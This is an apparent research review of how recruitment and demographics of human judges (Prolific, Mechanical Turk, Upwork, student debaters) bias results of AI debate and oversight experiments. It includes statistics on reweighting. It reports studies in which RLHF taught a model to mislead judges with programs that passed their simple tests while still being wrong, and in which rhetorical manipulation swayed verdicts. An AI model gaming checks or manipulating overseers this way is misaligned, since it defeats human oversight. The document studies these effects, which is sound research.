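| Behaviour | Do you use Twitter? | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Experiences | How often do sites ask you to agree to a privacy policy? | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Knowledge | What does it mean if a website uses cookies? | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
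| Perceptions | Will companies do what their privacy policies promise? | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Beliefs | Should people be able to have embarrassing photos removed from search results? | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Prolific members resembled the public in their beliefs and experiences, but they answered knowledge questions correctly more often and were unsure less often. Mechanical Turk workers also differed greatly from the public on these questions, but they were wrong more often. About 39% of them failed a check that asked them to define digital privacy in their own words, compared with fewer than 1% of Prolific participants.

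Tang and colleagues then tried to correct the samples. They kept only people who were under 50 or had some college education and who had passed the written check, and reweighted them by age, sex, education and race. The average distance from the public over all questions fell from 0.29 to 0.17 for Mechanical Turk, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for the representative Prolific sample. On knowledge questions, the representative sample was still 0.17 away. Prolific members seem to know more about technology than other people of the same age and schooling.

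The two and a half years between the surveys may explain part of the difference, particularly for questions about social media, where habits change quickly. The results can also go out of date. Research using data from 2013 to 2017 found Mechanical Turk answers broadly representative of Americans who were under 50 or had some college education, but Tang and colleagues could not reproduce that finding.

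The knowledge result is more worrying for oversight experiments, because judging whether a model's answer is right is more like answering a knowledge question than a survey about beliefs. If Prolific members also know more than the public about the subject of a debate, their accuracy will overstate what an average user could achieve. They might still know less than the professionals who oversee AI at work, so the direction of the error depends on the target population.

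### AI attitudes compared with an Ipsos sample

The comparison most relevant to AI comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks Americans what they think of AI systems and whether such systems deserve moral concern. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares answers collected in November and December 2024 from 1,099 adults surveyed through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 surveyed through Prolific's representative option.

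The Prolific sample came close to census figures for age and sex, but not for education. About 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample, and only 0.7% had not finished high school, compared with 10%. The Prolific participants were also more liberal and less religious. The two samples differed even more in their experience with AI. In the Prolific sample, 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI system, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample, and 31% worked with AI, compared with 19%.

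Even after weighting by census figures, answers from the Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific participants expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. For example, 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

The researchers then estimated how much of each gap came from traits they had measured, including age, income, politics and experience with AI. These traits accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Based on the same traits, the Prolific participants should have seen AI as more threatening than the Ipsos participants did, but they saw it as less threatening. Reweighting the Prolific sample on those traits would therefore not have reproduced the Ipsos answers. Most of the difference must come from something else about the people who join Prolific, or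 from how they answer surveys.

Some of that difference may come from the Ipsos sample. Ipsos recruited from several commercial panels, using targets for age, sex, region, race, education and income, so its sample was not random like Pew's. In 2026 Prolific promoted a comparison of 13 online panels that found lower data quality on platforms that buy participants from other sources. Prolific has an interest in that conclusion, but if some Ipsos respondents answered carelessly, the gap would partly reflect their mistakes.

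## Who the judges were in published oversight experiments

A paper on scalable oversight usually describes its judges in a few sentences of the methods section, sometimes with more details in an appendix. To interpret the judges' ages or nationalities, a reader first needs to know where the researchers found them, whom they screened out at the start, whom they removed later and how many remained, because the demographic figures may describe a larger group than the one that produced the result.

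### What "non-expert" means

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Judges chose between two answers without reading the story, while the AI models arguing for the answers could read and quote it. Software marked which quotes were genuine. Judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without any help.

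The paper calls these judges non-experts only because they had not read the story. The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and required fluent English and strong general reasoning. The recruits spent a week practising on 24 questions and seeing the correct answers. In a second week they answered 24 harder questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated low in quality. The remaining 21 spent another hour or two learning to state their confidence accurately.

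Khan and colleagues had a good reason for not using the answers to the hard questions to choose judges. They wanted a method that would work when nobody knows the correct answers. When they checked afterwards, the judges who agreed most with the others were also among the most accurate. But the ratings of explanations depended on the quality of the writing, so someone who judged well but wrote awkwardly in a second language could have lost a place. A vetted and trained group reached the 88% with debate, and an employee who starts approving AI drafts without preparation might do worse.

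The number of judgements can also make a sample look larger than it is. The final test produced 953 judgements, but they came from 21 people, or about 45 each. Some judges are better than others, so two answers from one person tell us less than two answers from different people. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where N is the number of judgements, m is the number per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If ρ were 0.1, the 953 judgements would be worth only about 175 independent ones for estimating average accuracy. The comparison between debate and consultancy suffers less, because every judge used both. Whether it holds for other people still depends on how typical those 21 were.

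### Student debaters, freelancers and programmers

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people rather than AI models wrote most of the arguments. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and New York University employed all of them at the time. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

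These participants were unusually practised at argument, and six of them had a professional interest in the outcome. The researchers wanted to find out how well debate works when people do it as effectively as they can, so they showed everyone the correct answer after each debate and ranked participants on leaderboards. Even so, in a third of the wrong verdicts the judge had ended the session too early, either after a single round or right after switching sides. People without debating experience might make that mistake more often, but a sample of debaters cannot show whether they do.

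Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two groups of judges to study whether training on human ratings makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. For questions about stories, they hired 35 people through Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For programming problems, they recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who had experience with Python.

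The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a story and ten minutes to check a program. Training made the model more convincing but not noticeably more accurate. With one version of the training, the share of wrong answers about stories that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. In the programming task, judges' overall error rate rose from 31% to 46%.

In the programming task, the judges' habits also shaped the model. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how their judges worked. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in an existing collection. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). After training,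 the model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the judges tried.

Professional developers might have tested the programs differently. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed read every line, though others treated passing tests as proof. If the judges had tried harder inputs, the researchers would probably have chosen a more demanding reward, and the model might have learned something else. When researchers use judges to design the training as well as to measure its effects, an unrepresentative sample can influence both.

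### The samples side by side

The table lists the details about judges in each paper's description of how they were recruited. "Not stated" means the detail is missing from that description.

| Study | Source of judges | Number | Screening and selection | Age | Education | Language | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Surge AI | 10 recruited, 8 analysed | Surge AI handled qualification; researchers left out the top scorer in each group | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
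| Michael and colleagues | New York University | 19 | Undergraduates had at least a year of competitive debating | Not stated | 12 undergraduates and a master's student; not stated for the six researchers | Not stated | Not stated, but all worked for an American university |
| Khan and colleagues | Pareto | 30 recruited, 21 kept | Vetted reasoning; agreement with other judges; quality of explanations | Not stated | Not stated | Fluent English | Not stated |
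| Wen and colleagues, stories | Upwork | 35 | Experience of reading and question-answering | Not stated | Not stated; some were college students | Native English | Not stated |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Universities | 10 | Experience with Python | Not stated | All college students in computing or electronics | Not stated | Not stated |
| Liu and colleagues | Prolific | 400 completed, 369 analysed | 100% approval rate; story check; reading speed | Mean 32; 68.5% under 35 | Researchers asked but published no figures; 28% were students | Fluent English | 35 countries |

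Only Liu and colleagues give ages or a breakdown by country, and no paper gives a full breakdown by education. Readers therefore cannot check whether the earlier samples were young, educated and Western. The undergraduates were probably young, and the native English speakers probably came mostly from a few countries, but these are guesses from indirect evidence. The 35 freelancers could have been mostly American or mostly British, and in their twenties or their fifties.

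Every paper in the table except the one by Liu and colleagues used story questions from QuALITY, which are meant for English-fluent adults with a college education. Bowman and colleagues added exam questions, and Wen and colleagues added programming problems. Much of the early evidence on oversight therefore comes from people doing one kind of English reading comprehension. Recruiting more varied judges for the same questions could turn the experiment into a test of English.

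One person can shift the average in the smallest groups. On the exam questions, the judge whom Bowman and colleagues left out got 84% right without help, while the other four averaged 57%. On the story questions, the figures were 89% and 49%. Including the two top scorers would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The remaining judges improved to 75% and 77% with the model's help, but the published averages do not show whether someone who starts at 84% or 89% would benefit at all. Some professionals who oversee AI in their own field may start that high.

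### Why results from different samples are hard to compare

Earlier experiments at New York University found that debate did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), paid workers chose between two answers about a story after seeing one argument for each. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

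The experiments differed in much more than who the judges were, so they do not show that debate fails with ordinary paid workers and succeeds with student debaters. In the single-turn study, workers could look at the whole story but had only 90 seconds with it. The judges in the 2023 experiment never saw the story, but they could question the debaters and prolong a debate for a small deduction from their score. The earlier studies also compared debate with having no arguments, while the later one compared it with consultancy.

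Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead of people, although the judges came from the same group. The debaters' skill can evidently determine whether a protocol works. To find out what the judges contribute, researchers would have to give the same debates to different groups of judges.

### Detective debates and manipulative rhetoric

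The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the most useful for judging current platform samples, because it is recent, uses one person per verdict and describes those people in detail. The researchers had AI models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, each with a known culprit. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In each six-turn debate, both sides described the scene, argued their case and answered their opponent. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

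Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

- **Anchoring** is the tendency to give too much weight to early information. The manipulated side kept returning to the facts in its opening.
- **Verbosity** exploits the tendency to mistake length for quality. The manipulated side added an extra supporting reason and more detail than it needed.
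- **Jargon** can make a weak argument sound expert. The manipulated side used legal or forensic terms that added nothing.
- **Fallacies** are errors of reasoning that a judge may overlook. The manipulated side relied on one, such as a false choice between two options.

The researchers made two versions of each manipulation for each side, which gave 64 manipulated debates alongside four ordinary ones. Each participant practised on a short debate, read one of the 68 and named the culprit. The researchers analysed 369 verdicts after removing two people who had forgotten the story's main event and 29 who had apparently read faster than 400 words a minute.

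Verdicts shifted towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. To obtain this figure, the researchers called the side that spoke first A and fitted the model

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX,

where X is 1 if they had manipulated side A, −1 if they had manipulated side B and 0 for an ordinary debate. They estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. The model therefore predicts that 69.3% of judges choose A when A uses the rhetoric, and 52.0% when B does. Half the difference between these percentages is the reported shift. It applies to whichever side uses the rhetoric, so it measures susceptibility to manipulation rather than a loss of accuracy.

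In the raw figures, side A won 70.8% of verdicts in the ordinary debates, 66.9% when it used the rhetoric and 49.7% when side B did. Side A therefore gained no votes by using the rhetoric, and the whole effect came from debates in which B used it. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so chance alone could move the 70.8% by about ten points either way. The study gives good evidence that verdicts depend on which side uses the rhetoric, but weaker evidence of how many more votes the rhetoric wins than a plain argument.

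The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. The researchers first tested the debates on six AI models, and kept a manipulated version only if it changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and no model's verdict in the opposite direction. The 8.6-point estimate is therefore for rhetoric selected for its effect on AI models, and ordinary AI arguments may sway people less.

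Accuracy differed more by speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias towards the first speaker. But the order was fixed within each story, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two. The same gap would appear if the second pair of mysteries was harder, and four stories are too few to separate these explanations.

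### What self-reported expertise did

Before the debate, participants rated their experience of judging debates and of taking part in them, and their familiarity with detective stories and puzzles. Afterwards they rated their familiarity with identifying biases and rhetoric. None of the measures of expertise was associated with higher accuracy, and none consistently protected people from the manipulation. People who said they knew the particular technique in the debate well were about as likely to follow it as people who did not (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14).

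Judges who reported high familiarity with mysteries were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who reported low familiarity. The difference was barely significant (p = .048) and was one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

About 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side afterwards. Of these, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others, but they were no more accurate about the culprit than the others. After an ordinary debate, where the researchers had added no bias, 49% of judges still reported some, compared with 55% after a manipulated debate.

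These results are a good reason not to choose judges by self-rated expertise, but they reveal less about actual expertise. Someone who enjoys detective stories has not necessarily learned to weigh evidence, and participants may have used the rating scales differently from one another. Participants also listed relevant professional roles, but the analysis of expertise does not use them, so the study does not show whether trained investigators or experienced court judges would have resisted the rhetoric better.

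### The 400 people who completed the study

Liu and colleagues describe all 400 people who completed the study, including the 31 whose answers they did not analyse. Of the 400, 274 (68.5%) were under 35. Among the 369 judges whose answers were analysed, the share was between 66% and 74%, depending on how many of the 31 were under 35.

The sample was young, with ages ranging from 18 to 73, a mean of 32 and a median of 30. A quarter were under 25, and only 18 people (4.5%) were 55 or older. In a group of 18, even a simple percentage, such as the share who reached the right verdict, would be uncertain by more than 20 points in either direction. The 8.6-point shift is therefore mainly a finding about younger adults. It might apply better to raters like those who trained InstructGPT, who also seem to have been mostly young, than to senior officials.

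The sample's level of education is unknown. Liu and colleagues asked participants for the highest level they had completed, but the published description and results do not include the answers. At least 28% of participants were students, not counting those whose student status was unavailable. Other Prolific samples described earlier contained many graduates, so this one probably did too. Liu and colleagues have released anonymised responses, which may make it possible to check.

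The sample was "English-speaking" only in the sense that everyone had to be fluent in English. The published tables do not give first languages, but only 28% of participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia or Ireland. English was probably a second or third language for many of the others, and three people explained their verdicts in another language. A fluency screener ensures some command of English, but it does not measure how well people follow a long argument in it or how easily jargon impresses them.

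The description "Western" fits the sample poorly. The largest groups lived in the United Kingdom (12.5%), South Africa (12.25%) and Egypt (11%), followed by Poland and the United States (8.75% each). About 46% of participants lived in western Europe, North America excluding Mexico, or Australia. Including Poland and the few participants from elsewhere in central and eastern Europe raises the share to 55%. More than a quarter of participants lived in Africa.

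This sample is much more international than Prolific's active membership. The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada account for roughly 58% of active members but only 26% of these 400 people. The requirement for a 100% approval rate may be partly responsible, since it favours newcomers, who are probably more common in countries such as Egypt and Brazil. Launch times may also have mattered, because the researchers released places in four stages over two weeks. Another study with the same screener could recruit a very different mix of countries.

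The participants lived in many countries, but that does not make the sample representative of any of them. The 44 participants in Egypt were fluent in English, had joined Prolific, an international research platform, and had never had a submission rejected. They may have more in common with other Prolific members than with Egyptian civil servants. The study also had too few people per country to measure how the effect of rhetoric differs between countries.

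### Claims about "humans"

The conclusions of these papers are often broader than their samples. The title by Wen and colleagues refers to misleading "humans", and both 2022 debate papers also have "humans" in their titles. The word is understandable as a short label, since the contrast is usually with AI judges, but it becomes a problem when a later paper cites the result as though it applied to everyone.

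Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with several AI judges and with people, and concluded that debate is robust to variation in judges' skill. The AI judges differed in ability, but the people had all passed the same vetting, training and selection, so the experiment did not test debate with weak human judges. Irving and Askell may still be right to suspect that debate works only above some threshold of ability. In preliminary tests on other questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, arguments from GPT-4 did not help the judge, the weaker model Claude 2. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

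Limitations sections rarely discuss the judges' demographics. Bowman and colleagues give six reasons for caution, but the participants' age, education and nationality are not among them. Liu and colleagues warn that detective stories differ from scientific questions and that their debates were tightly controlled. They do not discuss how few of their judges were older, although their published figures show it.

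Readers can limit each claim to the kinds of people tested. Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF made a model's mistakes harder to catch for native English-speaking freelancers with three minutes per answer, and for computing and engineering students with ten minutes per program. Liu and colleagues showed that selected rhetoric swayed English-fluent Prolific members, most of them under 35, after one practice round. Anyone applying either result to experienced caseworkers or senior programmers needs a reason to expect the same effect.

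## When a skewed sample changes the result

Some protocols may help certain people more than others. When they do, the estimated protocol effect, which is the difference in judges' performance between one protocol and a comparison (debate versus consultancy, for example), depends on who took part. A protocol that helps everyone equally will show the same benefit in any sample.

### Averaging over groups

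Suppose the target population consists of groups, such as graduates and everyone else. The average effect in that population is

effect in target = Σ (group's share of the target × effect in that group),

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. An experiment averages the same group effects but uses the sample's shares, so its error is

error = Σ (share of the sample − share of the target) × effect in that group.

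A group adds nothing to the error if it makes up the same share of the sample as of the target population. If the protocol has the same effect in every group, the groups' contributions to the error cancel, because the differences in share add up to zero. A skewed sample therefore changes the result only through an effect modifier, a trait on which the size of the protocol's effect depends, and only if that trait is more or less common in the sample than in the population.

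Suppose a protocol adds 10 percentage points to graduates' accuracy and 2 points to non-graduates'. In a sample that is 80% graduates, the average gain is 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4 points. In a target population that is 35% graduates, it is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 2 = 4.8 points, so the experiment overstates the benefit by 3.6 points.

With only two groups, the error is the gap in shares multiplied by the gap in effects, here 0.45 × 8. Researchers can use this to quickly judge how much a known skew could matter. If they have good reason to think that graduates gain at most 2 points more than other people, the same skew can distort the result by no more than 0.9 points.

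### Levels and contrasts

A skewed sample can change a measured level of performance, such as judges being right 70% of the time, without changing the difference between two levels, such as the 8 points a protocol adds to judges' accuracy.

Suppose that with consultancy, graduates are right 70% of the time and others 60%, and that debate adds 8 points for both groups. A sample with 80% graduates would score 68% with consultancy and 76% with debate. The target population, with 35% graduates, would score 63.5% and 71.5%. The sample overstates both scores by 4.5 points but gives the correct 8-point gain from debate.

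Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, makes the same distinction for political opinions. Mechanical Turk workers held more liberal views than the American public, but that alone does not show that an argument would persuade them more or less than other people.

The distinction between absolute and relative results supports Irving and Askell's hope that relative results would carry over better. The 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues' judges reached with debate probably depends on how those judges were vetted and trained. The 10-point advantage over consultancy is more likely to hold for other people. However, a hospital deciding whether its staff can safely approve AI advice needs to know how many mistakes they will miss, which is an absolute result.

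Differences in unaided accuracy can also change the measured effect of a protocol. A judge who is right 90% of the time without help cannot gain more than 10 points. If a protocol multiplies everyone's odds of being right by 1.5, someone who starts at 60% rises to about 69%, while someone who starts at 90% rises to about 93%. The effect on the odds is the same for both, but the weaker judge gains about three times as many percentage points. An effect measured in points is therefore likely to vary with any trait that strongly predicts unaided accuracy.

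### Reweighting 400 judges

Post-stratification reweights a sample so that each group's share matches its share of the target population. Each judge's weight is their group's share of the target divided by its share of the sample. In the hypothetical study, graduates get a weight of 0.35 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.44 and others get 0.65 ÷ 0.20 = 3.25. If there are 400 judges, the 320 graduates now count as 140 people and the 80 others count as 260. The estimated effect becomes 4.8 points, the correct value for the target population.

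The correction costs precision, because 80 people now supply 65% of the estimate. A standard approximation for the loss is

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²,

where w is each judge's weight. Here it gives 400² ÷ (320 × 0.4375² + 80 × 3.25²) = 160,000 ÷ 906.25, or about 177. The reweighted study is about as precise as an unweighted study of 177 judges.

Suppose half the judges use each protocol and about 70% of verdicts are right. The 95% margin of error for the protocol effect is then about 9 points either way without weights and 13.5 with them. The typical (root-mean-square) error, which includes both bias and random error, is 5.8 points without weights and 6.9 with them, so weighting would usually make the estimate less accurate in a study of this size. Weighting starts to reduce the typical error at about 820 judges. With 4,000, it reduces that error from 3.9 points to 2.2.

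### What weights cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If all 400 judges were graduates, the experiment would give no information about the 65% of the target population who are not. The researcher could only calculate how much the protocol would have to harm non-graduates' accuracy to cancel the graduates' gain. If graduates gained 10 points, a drop of about 5.4 points among everyone else would reduce the average benefit to zero. Readers would then have to decide whether a drop that large is plausible.

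Weighting also fails when the graduates on a platform differ from graduates elsewhere. Suppose graduates gain 10 points on the platform but only 4 in the target population. The true effect in the target is then 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 2 = 2.7 points, but the reweighted estimate is still 4.8, because weighting corrects the proportion of graduates and not how much they gain. Coppock points out that post-stratification cannot fix this when the effect depends on an unmeasured trait that also influences who takes part.

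Such traits probably exist, since measured traits explained very little of the gap in moral concern for AI between the Prolific and Ipsos samples. But that gap was in how much concern people reported, so it does not show that a protocol would work differently for Prolific members.

To calculate weights, researchers also need to know what share of the target population each group makes up. Most of these shares are unknown for the overseers described earlier, and census figures are no substitute. Coppock warns that the average effect in a whole country can be as poor a guide to the effect in one group as that group's average is to the country's.

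### Effects that recur in national samples

Political scientists have tested how much a skewed sample matters by running the same experiments on convenience samples and national ones. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) repeated 20 experiments. According to Coppock, the correlation between the effects on Mechanical Turk and in national probability samples was 0.75.

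Coppock then repeated 12 experiments on Mechanical Turk that researchers had originally run on probability samples, mostly national ones. The experiments tested whether information or a change of wording shifted people's opinions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and free trade. Across 40 pairs of effects, the correlation between the original and Mechanical Turk results was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction as the originals.

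Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) reached the same conclusion in a larger comparison, *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, which covered 27 experiments and 101,745 survey responses. They found that results agreed very closely across samples despite obvious differences in who took part, and concluded that effects in this kind of experiment vary little from person to person.

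These results are encouraging, but a skewed sample could still change the size of the effects. The correlation measures whether the treatments with large effects in one sample also have large effects in the other. If every effect were exactly half as large on Mechanical Turk, the correlation would still be perfect.

The direct tests for variation between people were also weaker than they first appeared. Coppock's article reported that, with 500 people per group, the tests had about an 80% chance of detecting variation of 0.2 standard deviations and about a 60% chance of detecting variation of 0.1. The article's *Errata* correct these figures to about 60% and 10%. For judges who are right 70% of the time, 0.1 standard deviations is about 4.6 percentage points. The effects in the graduate example have a standard deviation of 3.2 points in the sample, so a test like this would nearly always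 miss this variation, even though it makes the estimate 75% too high. The correction does not affect the agreement between samples.

Psychologists have gathered similar evidence in the Many Labs projects, in which many laboratories repeat the same experiments with their own participants. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reanalysed 70 sets of results from these and similar projects. They measured variation with a quantity called H,

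H = √((σ² + τ²) ÷ σ²),

where σ² is the variance due to chance within each study and τ² is the variance of the true effects between samples. H is the factor by which a single study's standard error has to grow to allow for differences between populations. A value of 1 means no such differences. The median was 1.08, so for a typical effect the standard error would grow by 8%. But four of the 70 values were above 2, which would more than double it.

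Most of those samples were themselves WEIRD, so the low values may partly reflect a narrow range of participants. Many Labs 2 found little evidence of differences between more and less WEIRD sites. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* criticises the project for scoring each site by the country it was in, regardless of where the participants came from, and for splitting the WEIRD label into separate letters without a theoretical reason.

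### Panels that disagree

*Exposing Omitted Moderators* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson, 2024) reports a less reassuring result. In its first study, 6,438 people from ten online panels and a student laboratory answered identical questionnaires. One experiment tested whether people tend to keep a preselected option about organ donation (the default effect). Another tested whether choices about an unusual disease depend on whether the text describes the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost (the framing effect).

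In standardised units, the default effect was 0.76 on Mechanical Turk and 0.29 on Prolific. The framing effect was 0.31 on Mechanical Turk and 0.96 on Prolific. Both effects appeared on both platforms, but their order reversed. A researcher using only Mechanical Turk would conclude that defaults matter more than twice as much as framing, while one using only Prolific would conclude that framing matters more than three times as much as defaults. A second study with new participants found the same reversal.

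Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues trace part of the difference to reasoning ability, attentiveness, accumulated knowledge, and experience with the experiment. Mechanical Turk workers were less attentive than Prolific members and had seen the experiments far more often. Attentive people showed smaller default effects and larger framing effects, while experienced people showed the opposite. In one of the later studies, these four factors improved the explained variance by 30% on average, compared with 8% for demographic traits. Matching samples on demographics would therefore have removed little of the disagreement. Attentiveness and experience are hard to use as weights because no census records them and both can change over time.

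In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data without the people who failed at least one of two attention checks, which left a sample of 4,037. H fell from 3.0 to 1.6 for framing and from 2.3 to 1.4 for defaults, but stayed at 1.7 for a third experiment, on sunk costs. They also noted that effects were similar in the three samples recruited through Prolific, so the disagreement may come more from how platforms screen and pay people than from differences between populations.

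Their reanalysis weakens the case that panels differ greatly, but by less than the fall in H suggests. H measures true variation relative to random error, and random error grows when a sample shrinks. Even if the true variation in framing effects had stayed the same, losing 37% of the participants would have lowered H from 3.0 to about 2.5.

The exclusions may also remove people who resemble real overseers. An employee approving the fortieth AI draft of the day may be no more attentive than someone who fails an attention check in a paid survey. Excluding inattentive participants makes results more consistent across platforms, but if attentiveness changes how well a protocol works, those results will apply mainly to attentive overseers.

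*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, another comparison of platforms, supports a middle position. It reports a framing effect on every platform tested, but of different strengths. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.51 on Prolific, 0.36 on Mechanical Turk and 0.24 on Qualtrics. After strict exclusions for poor-quality answers, Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics had similar effects (0.35 and 0.33), but Prolific's remained well above both at 0.52.

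This evidence justifies more confidence in the direction of an effect in oversight research than in its size. If debate clearly beats consultancy on Prolific, it will probably do so on a similar platform too, but the advantage could be 4 points rather than 8. That difference could matter to someone deciding whether debate is worth its extra reading time.

### Short surveys and long judging tasks

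Coppock's participants received a dollar for five to ten minutes of work. Most read or answered a short passage and then gave an opinion. Judging a debate differs from this in ways that probably make the effect depend more on the judge.

In a typical survey experiment, everyone in a group reads the same text. In an interactive debate or consultancy, what judges read depends partly on the questions they ask. One judge may spot a weak point and make a debater defend it, while another lets it pass, so the two read different arguments under the same protocol. Skill can therefore affect both the information a judge receives and how the judge interprets it.

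Survey experiments also usually measure attitudes, which have no correct value, whereas oversight experiments count correct verdicts. In Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues' data, participants' reasoning ability and attentiveness modified even simple survey effects. These traits are likely to matter at least as much when the task is to find a mistake.

Some survey experiments resemble oversight more closely than others. In two cases where results matched less well across samples, the task either resembled oversight or had effects that probably depended on who took part. Coppock and McClellan (2019) found that results from Lucid, a marketplace for survey participants, agreed well with American national benchmarks, except for treatments meant to dispel a false rumour about "death panels" in the Affordable Care Act. Correcting a false belief resembles judging a debate much more closely than reading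 an argument for free trade does. Krupnikov and Levine (2014) studied treatments that they expected to affect subgroups differently, and according to Coppock the correlation between their Mechanical Turk and YouGov results was only 0.41.

This does not prove that protocol effects vary widely between people. Few researchers have run the same oversight experiment on two different populations, so the high correlations from political science are still some of the best evidence we have. But they come from experiments in which effects seem to vary little between people, and oversight researchers cannot assume the same of their own experiments.

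The choice of task may matter more than the choice of judges, so a study that recruits a representative group of judges but gives them only detective stories may miss the larger source of variation. Holzmeister and colleagues also examined projects that tested the same hypothesis with different experimental designs on people from the same population. The median standard deviation of the true effects was 0.23 between designs, compared with 0.06 between populations. The figure for designs is uncertain because it comes from only two papers.

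### Prior beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested whether the effects of debate and consultancy depend on the judge's beliefs. They used Prolific to recruit 68 English speakers in the United States. Half held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

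The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes masks work could easily get this wrong, so mainstream beliefs did not guarantee correct answers.

Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after a debate or consultancy. In debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Both protocols had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges could not look at the sources.

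A session took about 11 minutes, and judges completed 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates on average. Those who did both therefore spent nearly three hours judging, far longer than participants in a typical survey experiment. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each protocol.

| Judges | Consultancy: accuracy before → after | Debate: accuracy before → after | Debate minus consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
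| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10 points |

If these group effects were exact, the overall advantage of debate would depend heavily on the mix of judges. A population with 80% mainstream and 20% sceptical judges would gain 0.80 × 15.2 + 0.20 × 4.7 = 13.1 points. With the proportions reversed, it would gain 6.8 points. The reported 10-point gain comes from a sample that the researchers deliberately split evenly between the two groups.

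The evidence that the two groups differ is only suggestive. Debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant for sceptical judges (p = 0.2), but that alone does not show that debate helped them less. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the advantage, measured as an odds ratio, was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). The data are consistent with an advantage nearly three times as large, but also with no difference.

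Almost all of the apparent difference comes from consultancy. Compared with judges' unaided first verdicts, debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points in the mainstream group and 7.0 in the sceptical group. Consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points in one group and raised it by 5 in the other. Prior belief therefore seems to modify the effect of debate when debate is compared with consultancy, but not when it is compared with unaided verdicts. Researchers who ask whether a trait modifies the effect of debate need to specify what they are comparing debate with.

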